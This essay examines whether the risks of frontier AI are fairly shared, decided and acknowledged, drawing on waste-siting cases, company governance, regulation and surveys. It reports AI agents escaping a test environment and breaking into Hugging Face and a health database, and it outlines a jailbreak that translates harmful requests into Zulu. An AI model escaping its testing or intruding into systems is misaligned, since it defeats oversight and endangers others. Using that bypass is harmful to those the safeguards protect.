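People who are equally likely to face a disaster can have different chances of dying in it. In 2006 Christopher Murray and colleagues used death records from the 1918 influenza pandemic to estimate that a similarly severe pandemic in the modern world would kill about 62 million people, 96 per cent of them in developing countries. Death rates in 1918 had varied more than thirtyfold between places, and income explained much of the difference. Deaths from a virus designed with AI might well follow the same pattern.

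Weak cyber defences can have a similar effect. In 2022 criminals damaged the Costa Rican government's computer systems so badly that the president declared a national emergency, and after another attack public hospitals had to return to paper records. But poorer places aren't always more vulnerable to cyberattacks, since a village without electricity loses little when the grid fails.

In Wolff and de-Shalit's terms, people without a working clinic have less secure health even if a pandemic never comes. A developer that knows some people are more fragile can't assess its risks as if everybody lived near a good hospital, even though it didn't create the world's bad health systems. Courts have similarly long held that someone who carelessly injures a man with an unusually thin skull must pay for all the damage, even if most people would only have been bruised.

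Governments that leave hospitals without staff or secure computers share the blame with the developer. Better clinics would save lives in ordinary epidemics too.

The complaint applies only to disasters that some people survive. If an AI system killed everyone, a clinic would make no difference. A child would still lose more years of life than her grandmother, but rich children would die along with poor ones.

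### A risk too high for anyone

A non-comparative complaint is that nobody should have to face so much risk, so it applies even if nobody would survive. One of the risk limits for the incinerator was a 3 in 10,000 chance of cancer. If Hubinger meant a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, each person's risk of death would be 1,000 in 10,000, more than 300 times that limit.

Other people give much lower estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) put it at 0.38 per cent, which is still more than ten times the incinerator ceiling.

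These figures deserve much less trust than an estimate of cancer risk. Engineers can check a model of how smoke spreads by measuring the air, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two. Someone who thinks the true risk from AI is one in a million can accept the ceiling and still deny that AI comes close to it.

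A risk that is too high for everyone can still be unjust if some people impose it on others. A few companies create most of the risk from frontier AI and billions of other people bear it, so those people have a complaint against the companies. The risk would be foolish rather than unjust if humanity were a single person gambling with her own life.

### A shareholder and a bus driver

Suppose a shareholder in an AI company and a bus driver are both 40 and expect to live another 40 years, or 480 months. A new AI system creates a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would soon kill them both. This risk reduces each person's life expectancy by 4.8 months. The system also brings better medicine and higher incomes, which the table expresses in months of healthy life. All the numbers are illustrative.

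| Case | Shareholder's loss from the risk | Shareholder's gain | Driver's loss from the risk | Driver's gain | Balance (shareholder, driver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.8 | 2 | 4.8 | 2 | −2.8, −2.8 |
| Unequal gains | 4.8 | 24 | 4.8 | 2 | +19.2, −2.8 |
| Unequal vulnerability | 2.4 | 2 | 4.8 | 2 | −0.4, −2.8 |
| Everyone gains on balance | 4.8 | 24 | 4.8 | 8 | +19.2, +3.2 |

If they gain equally, neither can complain of doing worse than the other, but both can object that the risk is too high for what they gain from the system, because each would be better off without it.

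With unequal gains, the driver's own figures stay the same, so he can still object to the size of the risk. He can also object that he runs the same risk as the shareholder for a twelfth of the benefit. If they were the only two people affected, they could share the 26 months equally, and each would end up 8.2 months ahead. But with a thousand drivers for every shareholder, equal sharing would give each person only about 2.02 months, which would remove the inequality but still leave everyone worse off on balance.

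In the third case the gains are equal again, but the shareholder lives near a hospital that would give her an even chance of surviving the catastrophe. The driver's figures are again unchanged. His comparative complaint is now about protection, and sharing her profits with him would resolve it only if the money bought him similar care. With the same hospital nearby, he would lose 0.4 months on balance, so he could still object to the risk, though less strongly.

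In the last case the driver has a net gain of 3.2 months, so he can no longer say that the system leaves him worse off on average. Under Wenz's principle he can still complain that he gets a third of the shareholder's gain for the same risk. Under Rawls's he has no such comparative complaint if every other arrangement would leave him with less. He also can't call the risk excessive if the ceiling exists to stop people from being made worse off. He can if it exists because some risks are too high to impose on people whatever they get in return, since a 1 per cent chance of death is 33 times the incinerator ceiling.

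People accept risks that high when they have major surgery, and they are often wise to. But a patient can refuse the operation, while the driver can't refuse the AI system. So his remaining objection may be more about who decided that he should bear the risk than about his share of it.

### Developers' children and malaria

Unlike the executives of Chemical Waste Management, who didn't have to live in Kettleman City, the people who build frontier AI would die in a global catastrophe too, along with their children. It is therefore hard to accuse them of shifting a danger onto other people to stay safe themselves. But their own exposure doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. A man who drives at twice the speed limit with his family in the car sincerely thinks it is safe, but he still endangers everyone else on the road. The reason for taking the risk also matters, since he is easier to excuse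 if he is rushing someone to hospital.

Developers could say that they are. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. Suppose AI will one day end malaria, and a slower, safer approach would delay this by a year. About 610,000 more people would die of malaria. Counting only people alive today, the slower approach would still save more lives than were lost to the delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If AI would also prevent other deaths, so that a year's delay led to ten times as many, the reduction would have to be more than about 1 in 1,300.

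Those reductions are small, and someone who shares Hubinger's estimate would probably think they are easy to achieve. But nobody can measure whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by that much, and the delay might even increase the risk if less careful developers caught up.

The calculation also leaves out who would die. Slowing AI down would burden children who get malaria more than most people in rich countries, who would wait for the benefits in reasonable health. Anyone who wants a delay for the sake of fairness has to take those children into account. People who cite the children as a reason to hurry also have to consider that existing bed nets and vaccines could save many of them now.

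## Whether people exposed to frontier AI risk are excluded from the decisions

The bus driver who can't refuse the new AI system might object less if he had helped decide whether anyone should build it. In California, a company has to name a site, study the effects and face a public hearing before it builds an incinerator, but it has to do much less before it trains a frontier model. How much influence the driver still has depends a great deal on which country he lives in.

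### Twenty-two people

AI companies choose what to build, when to start training it and how much risk to accept. Most people first hear of a model when it goes on sale.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board. The seven founders together hold one share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on nearly everything else, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them if most of the founders agree. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that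 the trustees choose their own successors.

At OpenAI, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, as Not For Private Gain's *November update* notes. But *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the fact that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine would be judging their own decisions if the Foundation considered overruling the company.

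Twenty-two people (seven founders, four trustees and 11 directors) have the final say over who runs two of the leading developers. Kings County's board of supervisors had even fewer members, but residents of Kettleman City could at least vote in the elections that chose them.

Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh profit against a public purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This resembles the all-affected principle, but under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, those people, including the driver, can't sue if the directors ignore their interests. Shareholders can sue over those interests if they own at least 2 per cent of the company or, once it is listed on a stock exchange, at least $2 million worth of shares.

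### What outsiders are told

Developers do have to disclose some information. They must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. US securities law required Anthropic to describe the dangers to prospective buyers of its shares. In June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the federal government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, but this is voluntary, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*.

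None of these rules requires a company to warn the public before training a model, and a company can't warn anyone about something it hasn't noticed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI took days to find out, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The complaint also cites a BBC report that an AI agent got into an Australian government healthcare database. Nobody had asked Australians whether they accepted that risk. Because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, a public hearing on whether to release the finished model would have come too late to prevent it.

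### Asking a thousand Americans

Developers have sometimes consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 proposals and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a "constitution" and trained a small experimental model on it. The public's rules and the company's own overlapped by about half. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's rules, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on being accessible to disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

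OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out ways of consulting the public about how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, and compared their judgements with its written rules. It changed some of the rules as a result, and rejected or postponed other changes.

These exercises had some effect, which is harder to show for the German repository conferences. Participants chose how a chatbot should talk, but neither company asked them whether to train a more powerful model or how high a chance of catastrophe would be too high. The people of West Warren faced the same limit over their hazardous waste plant. On Arnstein's ladder, such exercises are consultation, or at best placation, because the company decides which suggestions to keep.

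Governments and charities have asked the public broader questions, with less effect. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss what Europe should do about AI. By then, EU negotiators had agreed on the main contents of the AI Act. In Britain, a panel of 11 members of the public followed the debates around the government's 2023 AI safety summit. They attended the fringe events, while ministers and company executives met at Bletchley Park. Both groups made sensible recommendations, but no one was required to respond to them.

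### Who can stop a model

The American government showed in June 2026 that it can block a frontier model. According to an Axios report relayed in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat they didn't describe. Axios's source said the government had already tested Fable and approved its release. The Commerce Department then sent a formal order, and Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers.

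So the government makes some of these decisions too, but its intervention fell short of fair procedure. Officials gave almost no notice and published no reasons when they acted, so the public couldn't tell whether they were preventing a disaster or punishing a company.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand information, access an AI model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

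The summer's break-ins are the first test of these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered some documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Formal investigations could open in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some lawyers think the investigations will fail, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. If they are right, the law protects Europeans better from finished models than from the process of developing them.

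The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. In July 2026, two Republicans and a Democrat were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

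*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even the staff could use them. It would also let officials limit how quickly a company's models become more capable, which would give the public's representatives some control over the agenda. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

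### Objecting afterwards

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

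The second condition makes this a demand about procedure as well as safety. Even a provably safe superintelligence could not go ahead until people wanted it. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, or how to determine whether it does.

The institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible without regulation. The wording made this result likely, since few people will tell a pollster that they want something before it is safe. In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup's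 question did include a drawback to the rules, though people might have answered differently if the drawback had been a later cure for their own illness.

A gap between public opinion and policy doesn't prove exclusion, because people can take part in a fair vote and lose. Voters may also want AI regulated but care more about rent. But when four in five people prefer rules and Congress has passed none of the frontier AI bills, it is reasonable to ask who has had more influence. A political fund called Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million, much of it from AI investors and an OpenAI founder, to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, and ordinary voters can't match either sum.

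On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their evidence includes the summer's break-ins and the companies' own warnings, such as an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

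The groups could not sue on the ground that nobody had consulted the public. They had to use California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. They therefore argue that the companies have endangered public health and interfered with other people's computers, and that the groups have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverting resources can count as a loss under this law. The suit may therefore have a better chance of proceeding than it appears to, but the judge will assess the plaintiffs' budgets and the companies' conduct, and may never consider whether anyone had a right to be consulted.

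A successful lawsuit to freeze frontier AI would also exclude people from the decision, because a judge in San Francisco would be deciding for the whole world, including the parents of children with malaria, who are not parties to the case.

### Whether anyone was entitled to more

Defenders of the companies can say that elected governments are free to regulate AI and have chosen how far to go. Trump won the presidential election and has mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves. Voters have since given Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, control of the next Congress. An American who dislikes the present rules can try again to change them, like a resident of Nidwalden who lost the vote on the repository.

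This reply is strong when Americans complain that their government did too little, but weaker against the complaint that voters and legislators don't know what the companies are doing. Voters can't sensibly choose a policy on escaping AI agents if no one has told them that agents escape. Several generations of models can also appear in the two years between elections.

Few critics want everyone to have a veto over frontier AI, and such a veto would be a bad idea. No earlier technology waited for universal consent, and if everyone had held a veto, we would probably have neither cars nor power stations. Voice and votes are more modest demands, and there are precedents for them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT because people feared that altered microbes might escape. A board of ordinary residents spent months questioning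 scientists, then recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions, which the council accepted. The research continued, and the city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

But Cambridge was deciding about laboratories within its own boundaries. A town endangered by a model trained a thousand miles away can't make the same bargain with the developer, even if its voters have kept data centres out.

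Secrecy may protect the public too. If a company found that its model could help someone make a deadlier virus, publishing the details would be reckless. But this only justifies withholding those details, which the people at risk don't need. They could still be told that a company was training a much more capable system, how likely it thought a catastrophe was, and whether the model had failed its safety tests. For the details, they could rely on independent inspectors, a role the European AI Office could come close to filling.

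Secrecy is also easy to abuse. When the US Army tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, it told people nearby that an ammunition dump had exploded. The Army had a good wartime reason to hide the bomb, but families kept drinking rainwater and milk that fallout may have contaminated. Congress agreed to compensate some of them eighty years later.

The most practical objection is that giving everyone a say would be unworkable. A global referendum on each model isn't feasible, and many people would have to vote on something they had never used. Campaigners who want a referendum to slow AI down might also lose the vote. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States, although they were judging products rather than the risk of extinction.

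People exposed to the risk could have a say without a referendum. A randomly chosen panel could question a developer before a major training run, and the company could publish its answers. This would cost very little compared with training. Even on Hunold and Young's view, an emergency could excuse skipping this step, but companies have had time to consult a panel, since the race they say they are in has lasted for years.

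### Voters in America and everyone else

The reply about elected governments works only for people who elect the government with authority over the developers. An American can vote against a president who doesn't regulate the companies. People in China, the other country that hosts leading developers, can't vote their government out. A bus driver in Nairobi can influence Kenya's government, which could ban a chatbot but has no right to inspect a model in San Francisco. A ban in Kenya also wouldn't protect the driver from a virus that someone designed with the model elsewhere.

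Europeans have partial influence over these decisions. Few of the leading developers are based in Europe, but companies want to sell there, so the European Commission's threats carry some force. Other countries may benefit if a company makes a model safer to satisfy the Commission. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey across 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI well, against 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. But the Commission is not accountable to Kenyans, and it would have no duty to act if a risk fell mainly on them.

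In 2024 a United Nations advisory body checked which countries took part in seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the declaration from the Bletchley summit. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

Formal participation has since become much wider. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, though roughly 100 UN members did not. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an annual dialogue on AI governance, which all 193 members can attend, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. But neither the dialogue nor the panel can require a company or a government to do anything, so most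 of the 118 countries can now take part in discussions but still have no vote on whether a company trains its next model.

Giving each of them a veto would be hard to justify, since one government could then deny the benefits to everyone else. There is much less reason to deny them notice of a dangerous model, a published answer to their objections, or a way to claim compensation. At present they can lose access to a model without any of these. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Two weeks later the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 institutions, all American (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026).

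## Whether people exposed to frontier AI risk are denied equal standing

Misrecognition usually singles out a group, as when taxi drivers passed Fraser's banker but stopped for other people, whereas a catastrophe that could kill everyone does not. The governor who sited the incinerator by decree ignored all three towns equally. The bus driver who had no say over a new AI system seems to be in the same position as the towns' residents, as do eight billion other people.

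He could argue either that institutions give some of the people at risk less standing than the rest, or that people can lack equal standing even when nobody has singled out their group.

On Fraser's status model, the driver must show that an institutionalised ranking stops people from taking part in social life as peers. The law may contain such a ranking, since Anthropic had to warn investors of the dangers, and only shareholders can sue directors who ignore the public's interests. Companies therefore answer to their owners for a risk that everyone runs. A defender of the law could say that these rights attach to a role, as a shop gives refunds to customers and not to passers-by. But passers-by seldom run any risk from the shop, so the driver has part of a case. He would also have to show that the law stops him from dealing with shareholders as a peer, and in most of life it doesn't.

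The identity model requires damage to someone's relation to self. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64 per cent feared people would lose their jobs to AI and 56 per cent feared becoming mentally dependent on it. Unemployment can damage self-esteem, and dependence could weaken people's trust in their own judgement. But these injuries would come from AI that works, and people could suffer them without any catastrophe.

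Fear of a catastrophe might itself do some damage. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, argues, with qualifications, that members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers are unfree because they believe they are. Someone who decides against having children because of AI might make a similar claim. That claim would not apply to the many people who have never thought about the risk.

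### Safeguards that worked in English

After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments set up AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025). None is in Africa, though Kenya joined the network that the institutes formed in 2024. The reason may only be a lack of money. To show misrecognition, people in Africa would need evidence that developers or governments treat them as counting for less.

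Some evidence comes from a 2023 study in which researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu, and put them to OpenAI's GPT-4. The model complied with less than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but with 79 per cent when the researchers could try each one in several of the rarer languages. Fraser's term for this is non-recognition, since the safeguards were designed as if English were the norm and Zulu speakers did not exist. Anyone with translation software could exploit the gap, so it also endangered English speakers.

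OpenAI could say that it had far less Zulu text and started with the languages most of its customers used. That is a better excuse for a clumsy Zulu chatbot than for releasing one with weak safeguards. Still, weak safeguards don't by themselves stop a Zulu speaker from taking part in social life as a peer, so on Fraser's test they are more a sign that Zulu speakers are ranked lower than they are a completed injustice.

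### The people who label the data

In January 2023, *Time* reported that Sama, an outsourcing company, had paid workers in Kenya between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to read and label passages about murder, torture and child abuse. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that would keep such material out of its products. Some workers said the reading had traumatised them. Sama said it offered counselling.

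Low pay is a distributive matter, and the firms could say they paid about the going rate, since the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. But Honneth would think it significant that a company could depend on this work to make its product safe and still value it so little. More than 150 African workers who had moderated or labelled content for technology companies voted to form a union that May, so at least some rejected the low value others put on their work.

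These workers may well have suffered misrecognition, but they suffered it as employees. They run the same risk of a catastrophe as the receptionist.

### Forecasts by staff and by the public

Lay people who fear AI might suffer testimonial injustice if developers dismissed their fears as ignorance. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed a "night and day" gap between a wary American public and optimistic AI experts. In the center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But 57 per cent of the experts and 55 per cent of the public wanted more control over how AI affected their own lives.

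*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey that asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

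The comparison is imperfect because the public could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question, as the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. When the pollsters asked a new sample of the public in September, 44 per cent expected a Nobel-level discovery. Neither the different answer options nor the September result comes close to closing the gap.

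The staff can disagree with the public's forecasts without disrespecting the public, and the survey contains some evidence against the charge of contempt. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found this link very similar in the two groups, so they portray the public as reasoning much as the staff do but starting from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

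The gap between what the public and AI developers expect matters for consent. A nurse who tells a pollster that she is comfortable with AI may be picturing a better search engine. If the people building it expect something that could do most of her job, she hasn't accepted what they are planning. If they know this and still count her answer as support, they are taking advantage of her ignorance.

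In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen called fears of AI a moral panic and compared people who hold them to a cult, though his targets included scientists who had helped to invent the technology. As in Flint, people defending a project may scorn anyone who questions it.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson published a short article in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* At the time, companies were funding AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products, and the British government had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that a purely technical agenda could not deal with the dangers, and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

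In November 2023, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, said that governments had to address threats to individuals and communities as well as threats to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, complained that her speech still tied policy to the idea of safety. Two weeks later, a workshop at Stanford brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). A write-up by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society calls community advocacy groups "a notable omission" from much of the work on AI safety.

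Others wanted to keep the term narrow. Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor that it was absurd to put human extinction and the diversity of AI-generated pictures under one heading. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook papers on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm counts as a "catastrophe" or a "bias" depends on who suffers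 it, not on how severe it is.

Their figures don't fully support this. They defined safety narrowly, so most work on bias would count as ethics, as they acknowledge. They also didn't count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so an abstract about preventing a pandemic might not have counted. Research on smoke detectors seldom names the families it protects, but that doesn't show contempt for them. The papers also don't show a field absorbed in distant disasters, since only 28 were mainly about loss of control, deceptive models, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons.

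A stronger finding of theirs is that several papers published as ethics research reported that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues had found that such filters could be up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as other tweets. If a filter keeps removing what someone writes, she can't join a conversation as a peer, which is the kind of obstacle Fraser had in mind. Researchers who don't count this as a safety failure are treating the filter as safe because it works for other people.

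Silva and Oduro also note that most developers' published safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Tegmark is ranking harms by size, and extinction would kill Black people too. But an authority that always deals with the largest possible harm first may never reach the smaller harms that are already happening. If the same communities suffer those harms each time, the ranking in practice puts those people last. Making them wait is justified only if extinction is likely enough and the work to prevent it is useful enough.

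### People who may never exist

The claim that future people are denied equal standing is strange in the case of extinction, because they would never exist, and nobody can disrespect a person who never exists. It makes more sense for people born after a catastrophe that some survived, or into a world where humans had lost control of AI. They would exist, and the companies now racing each other to build AI may be giving their interests little weight, though Fraser's standard of parity doesn't apply across generations.

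Some people who work on AI safety give future people enormous weight because there could be so many of them. In their view, the communities that Silva and Oduro write about have the complaint backwards, because everyone else ignores the unborn. Both complaints could be right about different institutions. A company that hurries a model to market may neglect future people, while a charity that funds only work on preventing extinction may neglect people who need help now.

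### "They didn't ask us"

None of these groups is humanity as a whole. To complain simply as someone at risk, the driver needs an account of standing that doesn't depend on belonging to a despised group.

In 2018 people in Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars being tested on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother said "they didn't ask us" about being part of the test. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) uses this case to argue that imposing a risk can be a form of domination. The company had power over the residents, who couldn't easily escape the cars. It could use that power as it liked and without penalty, because Arizona's rules were lax and nobody had to consult the residents. Their safety depended on the company's will, even if no car ever hit anyone.

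The idea of domination comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. A slave with a kind master may always do as he pleases, but only because the master lets him. Pettit (2026) says in *Domination and Subordination* that people are free when they have enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A person can be dominated without knowing it, so the claim would cover people who have never heard of frontier AI.

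The driver can't move away from the risk, so he depends on the developers more than the people of Chandler depended on the car company. But their power over him is partly checked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees. A driver in Brussels, whose regulators can restrict a model, suffers less of it than one in Nairobi. Pettit also holds that an agent dominates others only if it knows about its power over them. Anthropic's warnings to investors show that it knows about the risk in general. By that standard, OpenAI wasn't dominating anyone through its agents' break-in at Hugging Face before it found out about it, though it knew that testing such agents was risky.

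The comparison with a master is also weaker because a master can punish a particular slave, who therefore has to flatter him. A developer can't threaten the driver with extinction without threatening its own staff, so the driver has reason to fear what the developer does but no reason to flatter it.

Elizabeth Anderson's idea of equality fits the driver's case better. In her 1999 article "What Is the Point of Equality?" she argued that egalitarians should try to end oppression, not compensate people for bad luck. On her account, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other could accept, and both take it for granted that they will consult each other. In *Private Government* (2017) she distinguished hierarchies of authority, esteem and standing. Others feel free to ignore the interests of people low in a hierarchy of standing. A company that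 puts the driver's life at risk and sees no need to justify this to him places him below itself, even if it treats everyone else the same way.

### The procedural complaint again?

A sceptic would say that the driver's complaint is about procedure. Pettit's theory implies that somebody should be able to check the developers' power, and Anderson's that developers should consult him and give reasons. In practice this means the notice, hearing, reasons and appeal that a fair siting procedure requires. If he got all of them, it is hard to see what complaint he would have left. Fraser, too, would put a lack of say under her political dimension of justice, so calling it misrecognition as well seems to count one wrong twice.

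Pettit's disagreement with the philosopher Niko Kolodny gives the sceptic further support. Kolodny objects to subordination, which means ranking below another person, and he thinks an individual can't rank below a collective body such as a company or a state. Pettit accepts this but replies that a collective can still dominate people. If they are right, the driver's complaint against a company is about its power, and the remedy is to check that power. The driver could still rank below the company's founders, who are individuals, but Kolodny requires a genuine relationship between the two sides, and they have never met. Maheshwari and Nyholm also allow that equals can dominate each other, as when two drunk motorists endanger each other. Neither ranks below the other, so domination can't be the same as low rank.

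Conversely, a company can fail to give someone a fair procedure while accepting that it owes him one. Suppose the driver writes to two developers to ask how likely they think a catastrophe is, and neither replies. The first has promised to answer every such letter, but its spam filter deleted his. The second read his letter and threw it away, because its policy is to answer only regulators and investors. If the first company found out, it would be embarrassed and write back. The second would say that it owes him no explanation and so has nothing to put right. That is a judgement about his standing, which a technical repair wouldn't change.

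The sceptic can reply that the second company has a worse procedure. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the driver should resent the second silence more than the first. Honneth can explain it as a failure to respect the driver as an adult who makes his own decisions. Fraser can explain it only if the policy is part of an institutionalised ranking. One company's policy might not be part of one, but Fraser would have more reason to object if the law also required developers to answer to investors and not to people at risk.

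The claim that people are denied equal standing therefore adds something to the procedural complaint against developers and governments that deny owing the public an answer, but little against those that accept the duty and perform it badly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work", and for *What 81,000 people want from AI* it interviewed users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. But it interviewed only people who already used its product, and it chose what to report. The driver could fairly tell Anthropic that its procedure isn't good enough, but he would find it harder to say that the company thinks it owes him nothing.
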